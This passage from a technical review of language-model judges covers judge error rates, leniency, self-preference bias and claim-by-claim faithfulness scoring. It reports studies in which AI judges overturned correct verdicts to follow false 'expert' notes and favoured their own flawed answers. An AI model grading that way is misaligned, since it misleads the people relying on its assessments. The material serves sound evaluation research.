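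Their second method fits the pass-rate equation to all the judges at once. Each of the 14 judges has an unknown sensitivity and specificity, and each of the 14 models has an unknown accuracy, which makes 42 unknowns. Each judge's pass rate for each model is one observation, which makes 196 observations. They then use regression to find the values that best reproduce those pass rates.

The pass rates alone cannot settle the matter, because lenient judges grading mediocre feedback can produce the same numbers as discerning judges grading good feedback. The regression therefore also penalises departures from the values that the human labels establish, most heavily for specificity. Without any human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model brought it level with the best voting rule, and labels for five brought it down to 1.2 points. (Solving the equation for *θ* would correct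 a single judge's score in a similar way, a method covered under corrections with human labels.)

The "maximum error" of 1.2 is an average over runs that each used five of the six labelled models for calibration and predicted the remaining one, so it is less of a worst case than it sounds. All six models were good at the task, so the method was not tested on a weak one. The test covered a single domain, and the newest judges were from the Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 generation.

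The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades. If one model's mistakes are harder to spot, the judge can rank it above a more accurate model. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of the correct answers from each of two models. It catches 60% of the errors of the first, which is right 80% of the time, but only 25% of the errors of the second, which is more fluent but right 75% of the time. The first model then scores 85% and the second 91%.

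### Newer judges and the direction of their errors

More recent judges do much better, at least when they have a correct answer to compare against. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge used the official answers to grade GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation. Its verdicts work out to a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, almost the reverse of the pattern in the programming study. This judge was too strict. It passed 62% of the answers, while people accepted 72%. For instance, it failed some answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific. Its *J* was still 0.82, so the two models from the earlier example would score about 79% and 60%. Both scores are too low, but the measured gap between the models is 19 points, compared with a true gap of 23.

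The largest recent comparison also gave the judges the correct answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten current models grade 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average.

Their measure of leniency is the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes. This differs from specificity, since a judge whose only error was a wrong pass would be 100% lenient. Wrong passes made up 81.3% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one, while accuracy barely changed. Lower reasoning effort affected neither leniency nor accuracy. The choice of model mattered most. Nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong passes, whereas GPT-5.5's errors on the items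 where almost all the judges agreed were all wrong rejections.

These accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. Where at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on a verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took that verdict as the truth, so a mistake that nearly every judge made would have counted as correct. People decided the correct verdict only for the remaining 47 items.

Other 2026 studies differ on whether judges' errors are more often wrong passes or wrong rejections. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 made 1.3 wrong rejections for every wrong pass, and that the Claude and Gemini judges made more than three. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, wrong passes made up 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) overstated the scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.0 points but did not change their ranking.

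Calculating specificity from these ratios requires knowing how many of the answers were wrong. A judge grading mostly correct answers will tend to wrongly reject more answers because it has more chances to. None of these studies repeats the programming task, which has open-ended feedback and no reference answer, so it is unclear how much specificity has improved in that setting.

### Why a judge passes a wrong answer

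Sometimes a judge misses an error because it has not been shown the evidence that would reveal it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system being judged had retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge was also shown the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

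On a benchmark of claims with source documents, access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge. Three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more had a *J* of 0.13 to 0.17 without the source and 0.55 to 0.59 with it.

In other cases the judge has all the information it needs but cannot solve the problem, or fails to solve it independently. Zheng and colleagues found that when GPT-4 worked through a maths problem as part of judging an answer, it often repeated that answer's mistake. A judge that can't check an answer has to guess, and passing it is often the better guess. If 92.5% of answers are valid, a judge maximises its accuracy by failing an answer only when the signs of error are more than 12 times as likely in an invalid answer as in a valid one. This may explain some of the leniency in the programming study, although the judges there had no direct information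 about how much of the feedback was valid.

A reference answer makes the problem easier but introduces other errors. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely on references alone reject correct answers that the references omit. If the reference is wrong, the judge may follow it. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges that received a deliberately false solution gave some correct student answers close to zero marks. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines cases where judges instead disregard the supplied answer because it conflicts with what they learned in training.

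A poor catch rate can also be unrelated to the judge's assessment of the answers. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its quality gate flagged none of 220 conversations, although the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. The judge's rubric had no category for most of these suspected bugs, and the gate responded only to crashes and fixed checks, so a stricter judge would not have changed the result.

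### Citations, credentials and a confident tone

A judge may also pass a wrong answer because it sounds authoritative. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) suggests that models learn to defer to citations because they learn from text in which people use citations as a shortcut to credibility. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests self-debiasing on wrong answers that sound authoritative, including one that cites a 2021 paper for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%.

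It is doubtful that this works well on current judges. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, inserted various flaws into good answers to 50 questions and had judges score them from 1 to 10. A factual error lowered GPT-5.1's average score from 9.20 to 3.38 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.96 to 3.22. An incorrect or irrelevant reference to an authority lowered GPT-4o's average from 9.12 to 3.94. These results are odd, because the researchers had kept a flawed answer only if a GPT-4o judge scored it 9 or higher, yet the same model's average was near 4. Still, the drop in scores is consistent with the finding that a fabricated citation, when it changes a verdict, usually counts against the answer.

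Credentials attached to an answer from outside may persuade a judge more than citations inside it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled responses with a supposed source. The judges, GPT-4o and a Gemini model, most preferred responses labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, a language model's, and those of unknown origin. A judge can check a citation against what it knows, and a bad one is a visible flaw. A label supplied with the task is harder to check, and the judge may read it as part of its instructions.

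### When the prompt already contains a verdict

Judges often receive the work along with someone else's opinion of it, such as a reviewer's comment or the result of a cheaper first screening. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that opinion is false. The judges were agents that could run code, query databases and open files to check whether another agent had completed its task, so in principle they did not need to rely on anyone else's opinion.

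Four judges each assessed nearly 1,000 completed tasks from five data sets. Each judge assessed every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then repeated the process with a note stating that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached a confident conclusion, which always contradicted the judge's earlier verdict. Automatic checks established which tasks had succeeded.

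| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if notes contradict only correct verdicts | Accuracy if notes contradict every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |

The judge that was most accurate without a note was the least accurate when given a misleading one. Sonnet's advantage may be partly an artefact, since Sonnet had also produced the work being judged in two of the five data sets. The last column is higher because a note that contradicts a wrong verdict is true, and sometimes leads the judge to correct it. Sonnet made 81 such corrections and 78 new errors.

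False "failed" notes overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false "passed" notes did on four of the five data sets. On one set of database tasks, false "failed" notes overturned 61% of correct passes, while false "passed" notes overturned 34% of correct failures. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repairs, where the figures were 21% and 36%. The judges were more inclined to follow the note than the work itself, so "agreeableness" does not quite describe their bias. In the pass-rate equation, false "failed" notes lower a judge's sensitivity and false "passed" notes lower its specificity, so a careless screening step can push measured accuracy in either direction.

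To find out which part of the note mattered, the researchers had Sonnet 4.6 mark the types of error in an agent's work, then measured how many more types it marked when given a note. When the note asserted that the errors were there, Sonnet marked 65% of the types it had left unmarked without one. When the note asked it to verify the same errors, it marked 22%. Notes attributed to an expert had about twice the effect of notes attributed to an earlier language-model judge, and notes containing "definitely" had nearly three times the effect of notes containing "possibly".

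In many of the overturned verdicts, the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. Brown and colleagues classified 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's this way. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had moved correctly to a new database, wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, and then failed the work because the expert had said it failed. The two open-weight judges more often stopped checking early or invented a reason to change their verdict. A panel of three language models classified the reversals, with Opus 4.7 as tie-breaker, so these shares also depend on language-model judgments.

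When the note came from an unnamed reviewer who claimed only to have skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete, the judges still reversed 8% of their correct verdicts, compared with 26% when it came from the confident expert. Some of the 8% may be ordinary inconsistency, which taking the majority verdict of three runs reduces but does not eliminate.

In a separate comparison, a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5% and its helpful ones from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues knew what kind of note the warning had to counter when they wrote it, so a general-purpose warning would probably have a smaller effect.

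## Do judges favour their own text?

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own output over an equally good output by another model. This would distort any leaderboard whose judge is also a contestant, and a model that trains on its own verdicts could reinforce its own preferences instead of getting better at the task. Zheng and colleagues raised the possibility in 2023, calling it self-enhancement. Later work has traced much, but not all, of the apparent self-preference to other causes.

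### Three proposed causes

In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models judge summaries of news articles. The better a model was at telling its own summaries from those written by people or other models, the more it favoured its own. Some researchers took this as a sign of situational awareness, meaning that a model has information about itself that is not in its prompt.

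The correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested that familiarity causes it instead. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. (If the model gives every token in a text a one-in-four chance of coming next, the perplexity is 4.) A model's own writing has low perplexity for that model almost by definition. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should favour any text that has low perplexity for it, whoever wrote the text.

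A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post about *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests another explanation, which is that a judge more or less has to answer the question itself and compare the two answers. Two runs of the same model tend to agree even when they are wrong, so the judge will often mark its own mistakes as correct. The reader adds that the same would happen with one person across two sittings.

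### When the judge's own answer is better

Counting how often a judge picks its own answers can mislead, because a strong model's answers ought to win often. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it awarded itself 52.3% of the wins. Llama, judging the same pairs, awarded Qwen 50.0%. That difference alone would suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself, but the majority verdict of three outside models gave Qwen 54.5%, more than Qwen gave itself.

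Chen and colleagues therefore define the bias as the share of wins a judge gives itself minus the share that outside models give it. The outside models' verdicts matched human choices on only 74 of 100 test items, so differences of two or three points mean little. Small models showed larger differences. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. This suggests that larger models are fairer judges.

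A judge that guessed at random would get nearly the same score as the smallest Qwen. If the judge's own answers should win 8% of the time, random guessing would pick them 50% of the time, which is 42 percentage points too often. This excess comes from an inability to judge rather than from self-preference, and correcting for the quality of the answers doesn't remove it.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

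Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They start from pairs in which the judge compares its own answer with another, and an independent standard (an answer key, a set of software tests or a stronger model's verdict) establishes which is better. A judge's vote for its own answer counts as legitimate self-preference if that answer is better and illegitimate if it is worse.

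Let *a* be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better. Let *L* be the average probability that it votes for itself on those questions, and *I* the same probability on the rest. The judge then gives itself *aL* + (1 − *a*)*I* of the votes, when it deserves *a*. Subtracting gives

bias = (1 − *a*)*I* − *a*(1 − *L*)

The first term is the share of questions on which the judge votes for itself without having the better answer, and the second is the share on which it has the better answer but votes against itself. Suppose a judge has the better answer 70% of the time and votes for itself on 90% of those questions and 40% of the others. The first term is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, the second is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the bias is the difference, 5 percentage points. Because the two terms offset each other, a judge can have no net bias and still vote for many of its own bad answers. Roytburg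 and colleagues therefore concentrate on *I*.

A high *I* may reflect poor judging rather than self-preference, because it comes entirely from questions that the judge answered badly, and a model that can't answer a question is probably also bad at judging answers to it. To separate the two, the researchers keep the rival's answer to each of these questions and replace the judge's own answer with one from a third model that also lost to the rival. The judge then votes again. If it votes for the third model's bad answer as often as it voted for its own, authorship made no difference. The researchers show every pair in both orders, average over all the suitable third models, and test whether the remaining difference is above zero.

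They applied this control to the experiments of four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. These are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer (%) | Votes for another model's worse answer (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general requests | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general requests | 39.1 | 32.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general requests | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
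| Llama 3.2 3B, multiple-choice exams | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice exams | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

The results show that, on average, the control accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, though the paper's abstract can be read as saying that 89.6% remains. The figure matches a simple average of the percentage reductions on seven of the nine datasets, leaving out news summaries. Some of these reductions exceed 100% because the judge voted for other models' bad answers more often than for its own. Capping them at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

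In 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge still favoured its own bad answers by a statistically significant margin; chance alone would produce about three. The bias remained significant in all six tests on translation and truthfulness and in 7 of 11 on multiple-choice exams, but in none of the four on news summaries, the task where Panickssery and colleagues first reported it.

The control also changes which models look biased. On general requests, Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest raw self-preference of eight judges, but none remained after the control. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest raw self-preference but the second-highest after the control. Someone using the raw figures to decide where to suppress self-preference, for instance by steering a model's internal activations, would have started with the wrong model. The control also reverses the earlier finding about size, since the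 largest remaining biases are mostly in large models. Those estimates rest on few cases because strong models are seldom wrong, and Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 wrong answers in maths.

The control is imperfect because the third model's answer only has to lose to the rival's, so it may still be better than the judge's own. That could explain GPT-4's negative result on summaries, where the third models were newer ones such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Shared mistakes, however, don't seem to explain the remaining bias. When Roytburg and colleagues used only third models that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own version by about 8 points and Llama 3.3 70B by about 13.

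### Self-preference with a checklist

One might expect a judge to have less room for favouritism if it ticks off specific requirements instead of giving an overall grade. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that judged their own and one another's work. They used requirements that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether a program passes a particular test. For each judge, they computed

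ratio = (wrong passes on its own failures) / (wrong passes on unrelated models' failures)

where both quantities are rates. A generally lenient judge would have a ratio of 1, because it would be equally lenient to everyone.

On the writing instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On the programming tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.2 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model also from OpenAI, had a ratio of 6.0. The other ten ranged from 0.8 to 2.2. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the denominator of its ratio, the rate at which it passed other models' failures, is small. A judge that passed 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' would have a ratio of 20.

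A strong model's failures may be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed at about 14 in each of the two hardest groups. For gpt-oss-120b it fell to 1.1 and 2.0, neither clearly different from 1, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias. GPT-5's ratio may still be due to repeated mistakes, such as misreading a specification the same way when it writes a program and when it judges that program.

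Pombal and colleagues also measured how the bias affects scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Because its requirements are more subjective, they compared each judge with the majority verdict of five judges from different families. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. The two Llama 4 judges, by contrast, were less likely to overlook their own failures than those of unrelated models. Self-preference was stronger on requirements about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

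*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank each judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. On the study's main set of questions, every judge tested ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer unexpectedly reduced the bias by about 8%, so keeping answers anonymous does not guard against it.

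### Twenty models and equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality altogether. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer. Two answers to the same request counted as equally good if their average scores out of 10 were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, with the pair shown in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times.

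As a baseline, the researchers also had each model judge pairs of answers by other models, after arbitrarily choosing one answer in each pair as the target. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4% of the time, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time and the target 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three had a bias close to zero.

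Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported the study as evidence that smarter models are not fairer judges and may be more biased. The results support only the first claim. The quality of a model's answers had no clear relationship to its bias, and two versions of DeepSeek V3 scored 0.024 and 0.226. Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, both capable reasoning models, did little better than chance at choosing between a good answer and a much worse one. Models had to answer with a single letter, which may not suit reasoning models.

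A more basic problem is that the baseline's target is arbitrary, so the baseline mostly reflects how often a judge sticks to its choice when the order changes. Subtracting it therefore need not remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers will choose its own more often than an arbitrary target, even if authorship does not affect its choice. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that it prefers a style it seldom uses. Separating taste from self-preference requires checking how other judges rate the same answers, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* does.

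Two studies that compared a judge's scores with other judges' scores found little favouritism. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gpt-oss-120b scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' consensus, but the study could not have detected small effects. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points more than other judges did, while a Qwen judge favoured models from its own family by 2.8 points less.

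### Relatives, training data and character

If the bias depended on a judge recognising its own text, it should be weaker for related models than for the judge itself. In the programming tests, GPT-5's ratio for its relative gpt-oss-120b was 11.9, lower than its ratio for itself. But gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 9.0 for GPT-5 and 6.0 for itself. Shared habits or blind spots would explain this second result better than recognition.

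Pombal and colleagues also tested the proposed causes on the nine judges with public weights. Perplexity did not account for the bias, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the programs most predictable to each judge. Recognition explained it better. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. However, the causation could run the other way if a judge tends to label a program as its own because the program looks correct.

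When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The judge may have favoured its own writing style. But rewriting also makes the judge's own text less predictable to it, so this experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of familiarity.

A judge can favour a model outside its family because of that model's training data. Developers often train new models on text from stronger ones, and Tech Times describes how a judge then rewards stylistic traits that came from itself or a relative. Researchers call this preference leakage. It can occur when the judge produced the training text, when the judge descends from the model that produced it or vice versa, or when both belong to the same family. Few companies disclose where their training data came from, so two models from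 different companies may be less independent than they look. The Decoder reports that judges also tend to favour models whose errors resemble their own. The researchers measured this similarity with a statistic called CAPA, which is based on how often two models agree beyond what would be expected from their accuracy.

Companies also train their models to have a particular character. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, gave the same stories to judges with different trained characters. The judge's character shifted its scores, but judges favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were no better at recognising the author's character when the author came from their own model family. Because a judge's character shifts its scores, scores from differently trained judges are hard to compare.

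### The effect on a comparison

In pointwise judging, self-preference means that the judge's specificity is lower for its own answers than for a rival's. Suppose its sensitivity is the same for both. The pass-rate equation then gives the judge's own model an advantage of

(1 − *θ*)(*f* − *g*)

where *θ* is the model's true accuracy, *f* is the share of its own wrong answers that the judge passes, and *g* is the share of the rival's. If both models are right 80% of the time and the judge passes 15% of its own errors and 10% of the rival's, its own model gains 1 point. If both are right only half the time, it gains 2.5. A judge with GPT-5's ratio, passing 20% of its own errors and 1% of the rival's, would gain 3.8 points at 80% accuracy.

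*Beyond the Surface* treats self-preference in pairwise judging as a constant added to the judge's total in a logistic model, so it mainly changes verdicts when the judge is close to undecided. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference much stronger in pairwise judging than with checklists or single scores, perhaps because the judge's own answer is easier to pick out next to another.

The bias matters most when models have similar scores. GPT-5 led HealthBench by about 8 points in the panel's scores, so a bonus of 4.6 points would not have changed its rank. The same bonus would have lifted Gemma 3 12B, at 57.2, above Qwen3 235B, at 60.5.

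A judge from outside both families is the sensible default when comparing models from different companies, because it removes the direct conflict of interest. It helps less if one of the models was trained on the judge's output. When a developer compares two of its own models, a judge from the same family may not favour both equally. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points and the larger Gemma 3 27B only 5.8, which cut the measured gap between them roughly in half.

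An outside judge also has to be accurate enough. Gemma 3 4B scored GPT-5 12.5 points too low on HealthBench, an error well over twice as large as the amount by which GPT-5 overrated itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored GPT-5 only 1.9 points too high, and 95% of its verdicts on code were correct. Using Claude instead of GPT-5 to judge GPT-5's work would therefore have reduced the error, but using a small model like Gemma would have increased it.

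## Measuring faithfulness to a source and to a model's own reasoning

A judge can check a summary against its source document, but the result still depends on what the judge checks, what it accepts as support and how its verdicts turn into a score. A model's stated reasoning is harder to check because no document records what caused the answer.

### Scoring claim by claim

The usual method splits a text into short claims, has a judge compare each one with the source, and reports the share that the source supports:

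faithfulness = (supported claims) / (all claims)

Suppose a hospital note records that a 71-year-old patient arrived with pneumonia on 3 March, took amoxicillin for five days and had an improved chest X-ray at discharge. It also contains instructions to stop taking aspirin and to see a GP in two weeks. A model writes this summary: "A 71-year-old woman arrived with pneumonia on 3 March and took amoxicillin for seven days. Her X-ray was clear at discharge. She will see her GP in two weeks."

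| Claim in the summary | Comparison with the note |
|---|---|
| The patient is 71 | Supported |
| The patient is a woman | Not in the note |
| The patient had pneumonia | Supported |
| The patient arrived on 3 March | Supported |
| The patient took amoxicillin | Supported |
| The treatment lasted seven days | Contradicted |
| The X-ray was clear at discharge | Debatable |
| The patient will see a GP in two weeks | Supported |

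A strict judge marks five of the eight claims as supported, for a score of 62.5%. A judge that accepts "clear" as a fair rendering of "improved" marks six as supported, for a score of 75%.

The split affects the score. If the splitting model keeps "took amoxicillin for seven days" as one claim, the strict score falls to four out of seven, or 57%. If it leaves a claim out, that claim goes unchecked. Such omissions seem to be rare in short factual text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response and three claims were missing, but 13 made no sense on their own. For example, "It lasted seven days" is hard to judge without the context that shows what "it" was. *DecMetrics* (2025) automates part of this check by merging the claims back together and estimating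 the probability that they support the original text.

The evaluator must also decide how to count a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as the patient's sex. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the judge labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counts in the text's favour. Under that rule, the unmentioned sex lowers the summary's score as much as the wrong treatment length does. Leaving out unverifiable claims would raise the strict score to five out of seven, or 71%.

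Some researchers score whole sentences instead. *Faithful by Design* (2026) uses a small model trained to estimate whether one text implies another, and reports the share of sentences whose estimated probability of being implied is above 0.5. The hospital summary would score one or two out of three, depending on the X-ray, because its first sentence contains errors and so would get no credit for what it gets right.

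The share of supported claims would have two problems even with a perfect judge. First, it doesn't penalize omissions, which need a separate score for coverage. The summary omits the instruction about aspirin, which may matter more than anything else in the note, but its score is no lower. Second, padding raises the share. Four more trivially true claims would raise the strict score from 62.5% to 75% without correcting any errors.

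When errors are rare, a few wrong verdicts can greatly change the measured rate. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a competition in which a Gemma 4 31B judge found hallucinations in only 0.08% of one system's claims, the lowest rate of any entry. With so few flags, there can't have been many false alarms, so the main uncertainty is how many hallucinations the judge missed. If it caught one in four, the true rate would be 0.32%.

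A stricter rule calls a text faithful only if every claim in it is. False alarms then build up with length. If a judge wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of supported claims, and its errors are independent, a flawless text with *n* claims passes with probability

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

At *f* = 3%, a flawless summary passes 78% of the time if it has 8 claims and 30% if it has 40.

### How well judges agree with people

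The best results come from short factual answers. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five doctoral students labeled 100 answers to trivia questions, and a GPT-5-mini judge matched their majority verdict on 99. The one mismatch was an off-topic answer containing "I don't know", which the judge recorded as a refusal and the students as an error. GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro also agreed with one another more than 97% of the time, but that figure excludes questions that any judge declined to label, and Gemini declined nearly 30%.

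These judges had a list of accepted answers, so they mostly had to decide whether two short phrases meant the same thing, which is much easier than checking a summary against a long document. The material was also limited in *SimXAI* (2026), where a judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply was faithful to the output of a tool it had used.

Agreement is more modest on news summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two judges with experts who rated how well 320 summaries matched their articles. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.639 for Gemma-3 and 0.532 for Qwen-3.5.

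Language-model judges have had mixed results on clinical text. In the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, 13 studies reported how often a judge agreed with experts, with rates from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. Judges did well at checking narrow statements, with 89% agreement over 13,290 propositions from accounts of hospital stays. They did less well at judging whole summaries. One study in the review found judges poor at detecting hallucinations, and in some cases their scores tracked expert opinion less closely than did BERTScore, an older metric that measures similarity of wording. Claude Opus 4.6 also did worse on altered material, with a kappa of 0.78 when it validated ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 when the concepts had small changes in them.

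A judge can also give different verdicts on the same summary from one run to the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on SummaC, a benchmark for judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. Agreement between runs, measured by alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. Accuracy followed the same order. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 59.1% for Llama and 79.4% for Qwen, which correspond to Youden's *J* of 0.18 and 0.59.

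Taking the majority verdict of the three runs raised this average by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points when they switched off random sampling, which makes a judge give the same answer every time. These drops were no larger than the typical variation between runs, so they are weak evidence of a trade-off between consistency and accuracy. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

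### Errors in the human labels

When a judge disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong or may measure something else. SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 news summaries, has separate ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers, and both groups received the same instructions. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with both groups. The judge's scores for consistency with the source correlated at 0.605 with the experts' average and at 0.025 with the crowdworkers'. The judge would therefore seem fairly good or useless depending on which group it was compared with.

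Each crowdworker's consistency ratings had a correlation of about 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't guessing. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did, and the crowd's ratings varied with the article but hardly with the system that wrote the summary. This made them almost worthless for comparing summarisers. The experts' agreement with one another may be somewhat inflated, since they saw their colleagues' first scores before giving their final ones.

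Similarly, one judge in the clinical review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

The way people label whole summaries is also a problem. Most benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, but ask annotators for a single label. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators go by their overall impression. If one sentence in three is unsupported, the strict rule gives the summary 0, the lowest of its sentence scores. The average is 0.67, which an annotator may well round up to "faithful".

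To test this, they had five open models judge every sentence in four benchmarks and checked whether the human labels correlated better with the lowest verdict or with the average. On two benchmarks, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, the average did better for all five judges. With Qwen3-32B on HaluEval, the correlations were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest verdict. On the other two, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the average did better for only three of the five judges, mostly by small margins.

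An unreliable judge could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm lowers the lowest verdict to 0 but barely changes the average. Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for the comparison to hold. In a manual check of 492 sentences, all five judges were accurate enough.

The more direct evidence comes from summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges flagged a sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reviewed 78 flagged sentences and confirmed errors in 61. The judges did worst on DiverSumm, which has the longest summaries, at eight or nine sentences on average. Only 5 of the 10 flagged sentences there were unfaithful, though ten is a very small sample. Some of the errors, especially in HaluEval, were stray text from news websites, which has little to do with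 averaging.

If the labels follow the average, a judge that gives partial credit will match them better than one that applies the stated rule. Choosing the judge that agrees most with the labels could then mean choosing the more lenient one.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for hallucinations in SummEval and in QAGS-C, a set of 235 summaries. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the benchmark label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval.

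On SummEval, the reviewers agreed with the two models in all 34 cases where both models had found a hallucination in a summary labelled consistent, but in only 21 of the 29 cases where both had found none in a summary labelled inconsistent. The original annotators seem to have missed errors more often than they invented them, which fits with averaging.

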